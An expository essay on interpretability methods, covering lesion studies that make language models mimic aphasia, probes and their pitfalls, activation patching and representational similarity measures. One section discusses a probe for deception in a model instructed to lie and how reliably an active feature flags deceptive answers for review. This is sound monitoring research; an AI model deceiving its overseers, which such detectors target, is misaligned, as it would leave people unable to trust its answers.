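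The search switches off each attention head in turn and ranks the heads by how aphasic the classifier judges the resulting answer. It then switches off heads together, adding them in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50%, and restores any it doesn't need. This succeeded in 38 of the 42 combinations of seven models, two stories and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). The method of *Emergent modularity in large language models*, which relies on similarity to patients' wording much as Wang and Li's does, succeeded in two. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers from damaged models.

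It would be natural to conclude that the models contain a circuit for grammar, whose loss causes Broca's aphasia, and another for meaning, whose loss causes Wernicke's. The follow-up tests contradict this:

- On other prompts, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The models were still impaired, and typically got 4 of 15 short questions right instead of 8.5.
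- The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and story typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion.
- A head whose removal made an answer look more like Broca's aphasia usually made it look more like Wernicke's too.
- Restoring a single head usually ended the aphasia-like speech, but the result was more often scrambled text than normal speech.

The search can succeed without finding a module because it has so many sets of heads to choose from. In Llama-2-13B, one Broca lesion consisted of 101 of the model's 1,600 heads, and there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ possible sets of that size. Lesioning some of those sets may well produce a Broca-like version of Cinderella even if no head is specialized for grammar.

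Steering generalised better than lesions. The researchers steered each model using the difference between its average activations on patients' speech and on healthy speech. On new prompts, steering produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. The difference between the two types may therefore be easier to find in the joint activity of many neurons than in a list of heads.

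### One core or several languages?

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of language models that serve one language or several. They trained six models further on English, Chinese and French and identified the weights important for all three languages and those important mainly for one. They removed the top 1% of each group, then tested how well the models' activations predicted brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language.

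Removing the shared weights reduced the accuracy of these predictions by 60.32%. But it also raised the perplexity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, which is worse than guessing at random among its roughly 150,000 tokens. A model in this state would do badly at almost anything, so the drop in accuracy isn't good evidence of a core for language. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing lesions that do equal damage to the model's general performance.

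The weights for single languages are more informative, because the models still worked without them. Removing a language's weights worsened predictions most for people who spoke that language. Removing the English or French weights also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers. This suggests partial specialisation within a largely shared system, much like the shared features for opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

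### Regions without neighbours

A brain region is an area of neighbouring neurons. These neurons tend to have similar connections and share a blood supply, which is why a stroke destroys them together. But the order of the neurons in a feed-forward layer is arbitrary. We could swap neurons 1 and 2 in Network A, together with their weights, and the network would work exactly as before. We could also swap the attention heads within a layer.

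A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so depth is a position in one sense. But findings differ on how the effects of damage vary with depth. Roll and colleagues found that early layers were the most important, and that lesions in the last 30% of the network had almost no effect. In the model that Fridriksson and colleagues studied, the earliest layers were relatively robust. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes work by Yang and colleagues in which early damage stopped models from naming pictures at all and late damage made them invent words. The studies used different models, tasks and lesions, so none of them shows what layers at each depth do in language models generally.

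The experts in a mixture-of-experts model offer another way to divide a model into regions. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes lesioning these experts one at a time to simulate aphasia. Wang and colleagues found that damage was easier to localise in such a model than in an ordinary one, but they caution that the router may be partly responsible. If the router sends certain words to one expert, removing that expert impairs the model's handling of those words, even if the expert processes them much as any other would.

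When position within a model isn't a useful guide, researchers can define a region by what its members respond to. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped sparse-autoencoder features that responded to similar tasks into 270 "parcels". One parcel responds to contradictions between statements, and its features are spread over layers 4–7, 11, 13 and 15. Suppressing parcels linked to an ability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. Matched parcels in three models also behaved more alike than random parcels did.

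The 270 parcels are more useful for summarising thousands of features than as evidence that a model has 270 parts. Grouping methods produce groups whether or not natural boundaries exist, and the researchers chose 270 because it scored best among the numbers they tried, from 10 to 300. The parcels also inherit the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

A region in a language model can only be a set of parts grouped by what they do. To show that such a set is a module for an ability, researchers need to select it using some tasks and show that it matters for different tasks that use the same ability. Removing it should also spare other abilities and do more harm than removing equally active parts. A search for a deficit shows only that removing some set of parts can produce a given kind of output. For example, removing the 101 heads in Llama-2-13B spoiled one telling of Cinderella. By contrast,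 the neurons that Han and colleagues selected using one reasoning task also affected reasoning tasks that they had not used in the selection.

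## Does a network use the information that can be read out of it?

A localiser selects parts by how strongly they respond on average, so it can miss information that lies in the pattern of activity across many parts. As Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) recount in *Decoding the Brain*, Haxby and colleagues found in 2001 that they could tell from brain scans whether someone was looking at a face, even when they left out the area that seemed to specialise in faces. They used *decoding*, in which researchers try to predict what a person is seeing from a pattern of brain activity. Interpretability researchers apply the same method to artificial networks. If the prediction succeeds, the information is there, but the brain or the network may not use it.

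### How decoding works

Neuroscientists call decoding from brain scans *multi-voxel pattern analysis*. They record activity while people look at, say, stripes that tilt left or right. They then choose a set of voxels, train a simple classifier on some of the recordings to tell the two tilts apart, and test it on the rest. If the classifier is right more often than chance, those voxels carry information about tilt.

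A probe is the same procedure with neurons, or entries in the residual stream, in place of voxels. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe calculates

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

Here **h** is the vector of activations, **w** holds one weight for each activation, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. Training adjusts **w** and *b*. If there are more than two categories, each has its own weights and constant, and the probe outputs the category with the highest total.

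Suppose a probe for plural subjects has weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0.

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | **w**·**h** + *b* | *p* (plural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| "Some old keys" | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| "The key" | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| "An old key" | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.12 |

Either neuron can have an activation of 3 whether the subject is singular or plural, so neither is enough on its own to identify the subject's number. The probe is right every time because it uses the difference between the two activations.

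### A probe can learn the task itself

A probe may succeed because the network has computed the property, or because the probe has learned to compute it from something else. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word.

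| Probe | Correct parts of speech | Correct random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labels, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between layers. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but the gap between their scores on real and random labels was larger for the second.

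Random labels are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same random label, whereas in real text the word can be a noun or a verb, so memorising is the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe got 74% of the random labels right, although other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. Control tasks are still a good way to expose a probe that can memorise anything, but they can't show what a less powerful probe relies on.

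### Information that is present but unused

Even a probe that memorises nothing may rely on something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that relies mainly on the identity of each word, since most words usually belong to one category.

Decoding accuracy in brain scans can mislead researchers about which area specialises in processing a kind of information. The visual area V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its neurons respond to a particular direction. Fewer than half of the neurons in the first visual area are sensitive to motion at all. Yet Ritchie and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the first visual area and only 65% from V5/MT+. Failure to decode can mislead too. In macaque monkeys, researchers could not decode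 the identity of a face from scans of areas where recordings from single neurons showed that it was strongly represented.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, argue that a signal counts as information only if some receiver uses it. They compare the brain to a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. One heater might stay on for as long as current flows, while another might switch on or off at each pulse. Measuring the current does not reveal which of these signals matters, because that depends on the heater. A researcher with a classifier is a different receiver from the rest of the brain, and may pick up signals that the brain ignores.

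In an artificial network, we can check what later layers do with an activation. Suppose a network turns a number *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and adds twice the second to the third to get its output, *x*. A probe can read *x* perfectly from the first neuron, but that neuron has no effect on the output. Real networks can carry many such signals. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least three-quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' joint activity therefore can't affect anything later, though a probe can still read them.

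Unused information also survives training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them. Probes of these networks still distinguished past from present tense with 78–83% accuracy (chance was 50%). Accuracy was almost the same for networks trained on both tenses. Most of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. In a related test, probes reached only 60–63% accuracy on networks that started with random word vectors.

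### Erasing what a probe can read

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how often BERT still correctly filled in a hidden word, and compared this with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

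| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common answer | Hidden words right, intact | Property erased | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Named entity, such as a person or place | 90.7% | 86.1% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4% | 31.8% | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 71.2% | 11.4% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

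Probes read phrase starts and parts of speech about equally accurately, but erasing information about phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while erasing parts of speech lowered it by 24. High probe accuracy therefore did not mean that BERT needed the information. The result for grammatical relations is uninformative, because erasing them removed so many directions that removing as many random ones lowered accuracy just as much.

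Elazar and colleagues erased the information just before BERT's final prediction, so BERT may have used phrase starts in earlier layers. They also erased only what a linear probe can read. Because erasing a property removes whatever is correlated with it, the large drop for parts of speech may partly reflect the loss of something else. When the researchers gave BERT the correct parts of speech and let its output layer adjust, accuracy rose to 66%. The labels can therefore make up for the damage, but they also gave BERT a hint it did not have before, the part of speech of the hidden word.

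### Probes in newer models

More recent studies also find that a network may not use information that a probe can read from it, and one finds the reverse as well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes transformers that count the objects in a picture, which they process as a set of small patches. In the last layer, a probe could accurately read the total from the activations of patches that contained objects, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although the probe read the total poorly. A likely reason is that each patch contributes its own object to a total that the network computes elsewhere, and a probe for the total would miss this contribution.

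Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The model was instructed to be deceptive and answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how much a small change in each would affect the answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

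Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and random features 1%. On statements not used for the rankings, the difference was smaller, 12% against 8.5%.

The study's results are less damaging to probes than its title suggests. A feature can match a probe's weights perfectly but contribute nothing to its readings, because the feature may never be active on the statements being tested. When the researchers chose 16 features using their activations as well as the probe's weights, removing those features changed 17.6% of the answers. The features that drove this probe's readings therefore did influence the model, which the researchers had missed when they looked only at the probe's weights.

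It is less clear that these features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and the model became no more accurate. This could also happen if the features simply promoted the word "True".

### From an active feature to a conclusion

Suppose a feature is active in 90% of a model's deceptive answers and in only 5% of its honest ones. When the feature is active, it is tempting to conclude that the model is being deceptive. Whether this is right depends on how common deception is. If 1% of answers are deceptive, 10,000 answers would divide like this:

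| Type of answer | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The feature is active in 585 answers, of which 90 are deceptive, or about 15%. In general,

P(deceptive given active) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Neuroscientists call this kind of argument *reverse inference*. Experiments usually show that a mental process activates a brain area. Reverse inference concludes from activity in that area that the person must be engaged in that process. Russell Poldrack drew attention to the problem with this inference in 2006. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that the problem arises because a single brain system is rarely tied to a single function.

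Laboratory tests can hide the problem because researchers often use equal numbers of deceptive and honest examples. In such a test, 95% of the answers for which the feature is active would be deceptive, compared with 15% in ordinary use.

Reducing false alarms helps most. If the feature were active in only 0.1% of honest answers, 90% of the answers in which it was active would be deceptive. Requiring a second feature with the original rates to be active too would raise the figure from 15% to 77%, provided that the two features make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent if, for example, both features were also active in honest summaries of crime novels. Even at 15%, the feature would be useful for deciding which answers to check, though it would be a poor basis for accusing the model of deception in any one case. A reviewer could find 90 of the 100 deceptive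 answers by reading 585 answers instead of 10,000.

### Can a successful patch mislead?

Like probes, interventions can mislead researchers about whether a network uses a direction. Patching the direction from one run into another can change the output as expected even when the network does not use it. Makelov and colleagues showed this with the network described above, whose activations are (*x*, 0, *x*). The table shows what happens when a researcher runs this network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5.

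| What the researcher patches | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction "neuron 1 plus neuron 2" | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Neuron 3 carries the signal, but patching the direction in the last row works equally well, even though patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone does nothing. The activations of neurons 1 and 2 add up to 1 in the original run and 5 in the other, so the patch adds 4, split equally between them. The increase in neuron 1 has no effect, but neuron 2, which is 0 on every real input, rises to 2 and adds 4 to the output. The patch activates a *dormant pathway*, one that the network never uses on real inputs.

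The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task described earlier in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The model uses information about which name came first. The researchers trained a search method to find directions that, when patched, would make the model choose the wrong name. They also repeated each patch without the part of the direction that can't affect later layers.

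| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% means that the two names score equally on average. The direction in the feed-forward layer appears to carry the information, but most of its effect depends on a part of it that is disconnected from the output. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without that part.

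Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it would reject even neuron 3 in the small network. Neuron 3's direction is (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which adds 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0 to the output, and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect.

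That figure depends on leaving the remainder short. A patch is supposed to copy the other run's value along a direction, which requires scaling the direction to length 1. With that scaling, the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so neuron 3 passes the test. But the misleading direction passes too, because its remainder points the same way. The test does fail in this network, but because both directions pass, not because the right one is rejected. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where a layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

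Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in such a small network, because one can redescribe its three activations so that the directions swap roles. In GPT-2, such a redescription would have to mix activations from different components, which makes the distinction easier to defend.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the feed-forward layer switched only 4% of answers, which they would treat as a failed search. They add that the right name's lead can halve without changing behaviour, for example if its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But in these sentences the right name was typically about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Reducing its lead by 46.7% would leave it about six times as probable, a substantial change. Several components with such an effect could together switch the answer.

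Their objection to another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only make the model output "Paris" and have nothing to do with where the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location. Dormant pathways are still a plausible explanation for the earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to hold it, because an edit can also activate such a pathway.

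Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly *increased* the right name's lead, so the large effect of patching one direction in it is unlikely to reflect what the layer normally does. This is the most convincing evidence in the dispute, and it doesn't depend on how anyone divides up a direction. The layer could contain two real signals that cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts would have to contain such a pair.

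### Building a case for use

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model uses a direction for grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are". A probe should be able to read the subject's number from that direction in sentences with new nouns and in phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. If it fails on such phrases, the direction might only represent the number of the last noun.

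The probe's mistakes are useful evidence too. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to tell shapes apart. Scans of two visual regions revealed the shape's category, and in one region but not the other, this depended on whether the person answered correctly. That region is the better candidate for guiding the answer. Likewise, if the model uses the information the probe reads, the probe should tend to read "plural" when the model wrongly writes "are" after "The key to the cabinets". Such a match isn't conclusive, since an unused copy of the information would contain the same mistakes.

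The researcher therefore has to intervene. Patching the direction between matched sentences, which uses only values that occur in ordinary text, should swap "is" and "are". Patching the whole component should have a similar effect, and the verb's tense should stay the same. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking that later states in the network change as expected, which here would include the parts that promote "is" and "are".

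Finally, the claim should predict something that wasn't used to find the direction. For example, patching the direction might also change a later "it" to "they", or the researcher might use it to find new sentences on which the model will make mistakes. The study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters combined decoding, intervention and a successful prediction of this kind. For the truth probe in Gemma, there is evidence from decoding and some from intervention, but no such prediction. A good next test would be whether the same features still matter when the model is asked to answer with other words, such as "correct" and "incorrect".

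## What does it show when two networks represent things alike?

A probe tests for one property at a time. Researchers can also compare everything that two layers represent, even if the layers belong to different networks. If two models represent their inputs in the same way, an explanation of one might also hold for the other, which could save a lot of work. But the usual measures of similarity can give very different results for the same two networks.

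### Comparing distances instead of neurons

We can't compare neuron 1 in one network with neuron 1 in another, because the order of neurons is arbitrary and the networks may have different numbers of them. Neuroscientists have a similar problem matching a model's units with voxels in a brain scan, or one species' brain with another's. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a solution in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Their method, RSA, measures how far apart each system places the same pairs of inputs, then compares those distances across systems.

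Suppose we show four pictures to Network D, which has two neurons, and to Network E, which has three.

| Picture | Activations in D | Activations in E |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Dog | 0, 3 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Car | 4, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Truck | 4, 3 | 0, 2, 3 |

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the summed squared differences between their activations. For the cat and the car in Network E, it is √(16 + 0 + 9) = 5.

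| Pair | Distance in D | Distance in E |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 1.0 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 5.0 |
| Cat and truck | 5 | 5.4 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 5.1 |
| Dog and truck | 4 | 5.1 |
| Car and truck | 3 | 2.0 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of distances, which gives 0.87. Both networks group the animals together and the vehicles together, but E does so more sharply. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a table of distances as a record of which distinctions a system emphasises.

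Researchers can also compare the columns in other ways, such as with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. *Comparing RDMs*, a guide to the RSA software package rsatoolbox, recommends choosing a method based on what the model is meant to predict. With brain recordings, researchers can almost never predict the exact size of the distances, because the amount of noise varies.

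Now we rotate Network D's activations. The new neuron 1 is 0.6 times the old neuron 1 minus 0.8 times the old neuron 2, plus 2.4 to keep it from going below zero. The new neuron 2 is 0.8 times the old neuron 1 plus 0.6 times the old neuron 2.

| Picture | D | D after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0, 0 | 2.4, 0 |
| Dog | 0, 3 | 0, 1.8 |
| Car | 4, 0 | 4.8, 3.2 |
| Truck | 4, 3 | 2.4, 5.0 |

Neuron 1 used to respond only to vehicles. Now it responds most to the car, half as much to the cat and the truck, and not at all to the dog. Neuron 2's tuning has changed too, but all six distances are the same. RSA therefore can't help settle whether individual neurons have clear meanings, because it gives the same result either way.

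### Centred kernel alignment

The most common measure for artificial networks is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let **X** be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let **Y** be the same for the other layer. After subtracting each neuron's average from its column, the linear version is

CKA = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

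**Y**ᵀ**X** is a table with one number for each pair of neurons, one from each network. The number is large if the two neurons rise and fall together. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a table. For Networks D and E, the result is 424 / (18.4 × 25.4), or 0.91. As with RSA, rotation doesn't affect CKA, so D and its rotated version score 1.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as an alternative to measures based on *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA). CCA ignores stretching and skewing as well as rotation, all of which the next layer could undo by adjusting its weights. But if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, stretching and skewing can move the points representing the inputs almost anywhere, so CCA gives the same score whatever the layer represents.

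Networks A and B from the first section show how much the choice of measure matters. They give the same verdict on every input, and differ only in neuron 1 and how the layer uses it. For one example each of "good", "not good" and any other word, RSA gives a correlation of −0.5, CKA gives 0.70 and CCA gives a perfect 1. CCA gives 1 because B's neuron 1 always equals A's neuron 1 minus A's neuron 2. RSA's score is negative because "not good" is closer to "good" than to other words in A, but closer to other words in B. Each score is correct for the differences its measure counts, so it means little unless we know which differences those are.

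Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks with the same design and different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With a good measure, this should usually be the layer at the same depth.

| Measure | Right layer chosen |
|---|---|
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

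In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, so CKA's advantage partly depends on the type of network.

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to show that a network can be too deep. When they made an image network eight times deeper, more than half of its layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. The accuracy of probes stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that these layers added little. Other comparisons showed that wider networks resemble one another more, and that networks trained on different image sets have similar early layers but less similar late ones.

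Neuroscientists use RSA to compare networks with brains. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a study in which the later layers of an image network matched a high-level visual area better than any of 27 simpler models did. But raw pixels, or a network with random weights, can also match some of the activity in visual areas, so a positive score is not enough to show that a network has learned to see as we do.

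### Do large models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used these measures in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. If this is right, much of what researchers learn about one large model should apply to others.

Huh and colleagues mainly used a simpler measure than CKA. For each of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the picture's caption, and counted how many of these captions belonged to the ten pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had representations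 more similar to one another.

The highest score for a language model and a vision model was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two shared about 1.6 of the ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They also offer a theoretical reason for convergence. Some training methods lead a network to represent two things as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The ideal similarity is

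PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

Suppose dogs and leads each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear in 0.5%. By chance they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes, so they appear together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.9. If pictures and captions each recorded every scene completely, this number would be the same for both, and so would the representations. But no picture can fully express "I believe in the freedom of speech", as the paper itself points out, and most captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

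Later studies have questioned the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models might score higher even if their representations were no more alike. First, CKA is too high when there are few inputs relative to the number of neurons. For two layers of *d* neurons with independent random activations on *n* inputs, the expected score is roughly *d* / (*n* + *d*). With 4,096 neurons, this is 0.80 for 1,024 inputs and 0.09 for 40,960. The bias is smaller in real networks, whose neurons are correlated, but it still increases with width. Second, researchers often report the score of the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

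To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then counted only the part of a score above a threshold set by the shuffled data. For example, if the raw score is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the corrected score is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

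The correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the threshold for the best pair of layers can rise with model size. In one family of language models, correcting the best score turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they instead compared layers at a fixed depth, either the middle or the end, the CKA trend kept its direction after correction. They leave open whether models are also converging in overall geometry.

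*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in the evidence from neighbours. With only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include pictures that have little to do with it, because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car.

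| Pictures and captions to choose from | Shared share of the ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.008 |

Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the collection of inputs grew. Agreement between vision and language models fell when the researchers counted the ten nearest inputs, but stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1%. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute at least part of the drop to ten neighbours covering a much smaller region in a larger collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree on broad categories, but there is little evidence that they agree on finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend towards greater agreement levels off in recent language models.

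*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) tries to separate relations between inputs from exact distances. It compares *minimum spanning trees*, which link all the inputs using the least total distance, and concludes that models share large-scale structure as well as neighbours. But such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared, so the trees add little evidence beyond shared neighbours.

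Similarity can also come from a shared design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. So a score of 0.6 between two transformers is not by itself evidence that they have learned the same things. In the same study, trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

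Two networks might represent things alike because they picked up the same misleading correlations from similar data, so even real agreement would not show that models are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

### When scores and behaviour come apart

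CKA can change greatly without any change in behaviour. Suppose a later neuron in Network D classifies a picture as a vehicle if neuron 1's activation is above 2. If we raise neuron 1's activation for the truck from 4 to 40, all four pictures are still classified correctly, but the CKA between the original and altered versions is only 0.52. Conversely, two otherwise unrelated networks have a CKA close to 1 if the same input produces an enormous activation in both.

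In 2022, Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed that moving the points that represent some of the inputs can change CKA substantially, even if the categories remain just as easy to separate. They also trained networks to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores between their layers, with little change in accuracy.

Behaviour can also change greatly while CKA barely changes. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights each direction by its variance, so directions with little variance barely affect it. In the earlier two-light task, for example, a linear readout needed a principal component that held only about 6% of the variance, yet the CKA between the activations with and without that component is 0.997.

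Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in 2021 that a good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They compared networks with different random starting weights and removed principal components from their layers. They checked whether the similarity scores tracked differences in function, such as the accuracy of probes or performance on unfamiliar data. Every measure had weaknesses, and CKA was insensitive to the loss of low-variance components. An older method, *Procrustes distance*, did surprisingly well. It rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap.

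### Simple features take up more of the variance

The low-variance parts of a representation matter partly because important features can account for very different shares of the variance. In 2024, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to report several features of each input, some of which took more computation than others. Even when a network reported all of them equally well, the simple features usually accounted for much more of the variance in its activations. Features that the network learned earlier also tended to have a larger share, as did features that came earlier in the output of transformers.

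This means a comparison can mostly reflect the simple features. Suppose four networks process pictures. A simple feature is whether the picture is bright, and a complex one is whether it contains an odd number of objects. The two features are independent, and each is present in half of the pictures.

| Network | Variance due to brightness | Variance due to odd or even | CKA with Network F |
|---|---|---|---|
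| F | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 9 | 0 | 0.99 |
| H | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| J | 1 | 9 | 0.22 |

Networks F and J can both output both features perfectly, but their similarity score is only 0.22. G has no information about whether the number of objects is odd, yet by the same measure it is almost identical to F. Someone who relied on these scores would choose G over J as a guide to how F works, and would learn nothing about how F counts.

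The same bias affects other methods that favour high variance, including principal component analysis and comparisons with brains. Two systems that share only their simple features can still appear very similar. In a 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues discuss an extreme case, *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer's internal states look unrelated to the data, but the calculation is correct. Trained networks are unlikely to be so obscure, but the example shows that activity patterns can, in principle, be a very poor guide to the computation.

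### Similar for different reasons

Two systems can also have the same table of distances because two features of the inputs always occur together. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs is on grass and every vehicle is on a road. A network that represents only the background will then have much the same distances between photographs as one that represents only the object.

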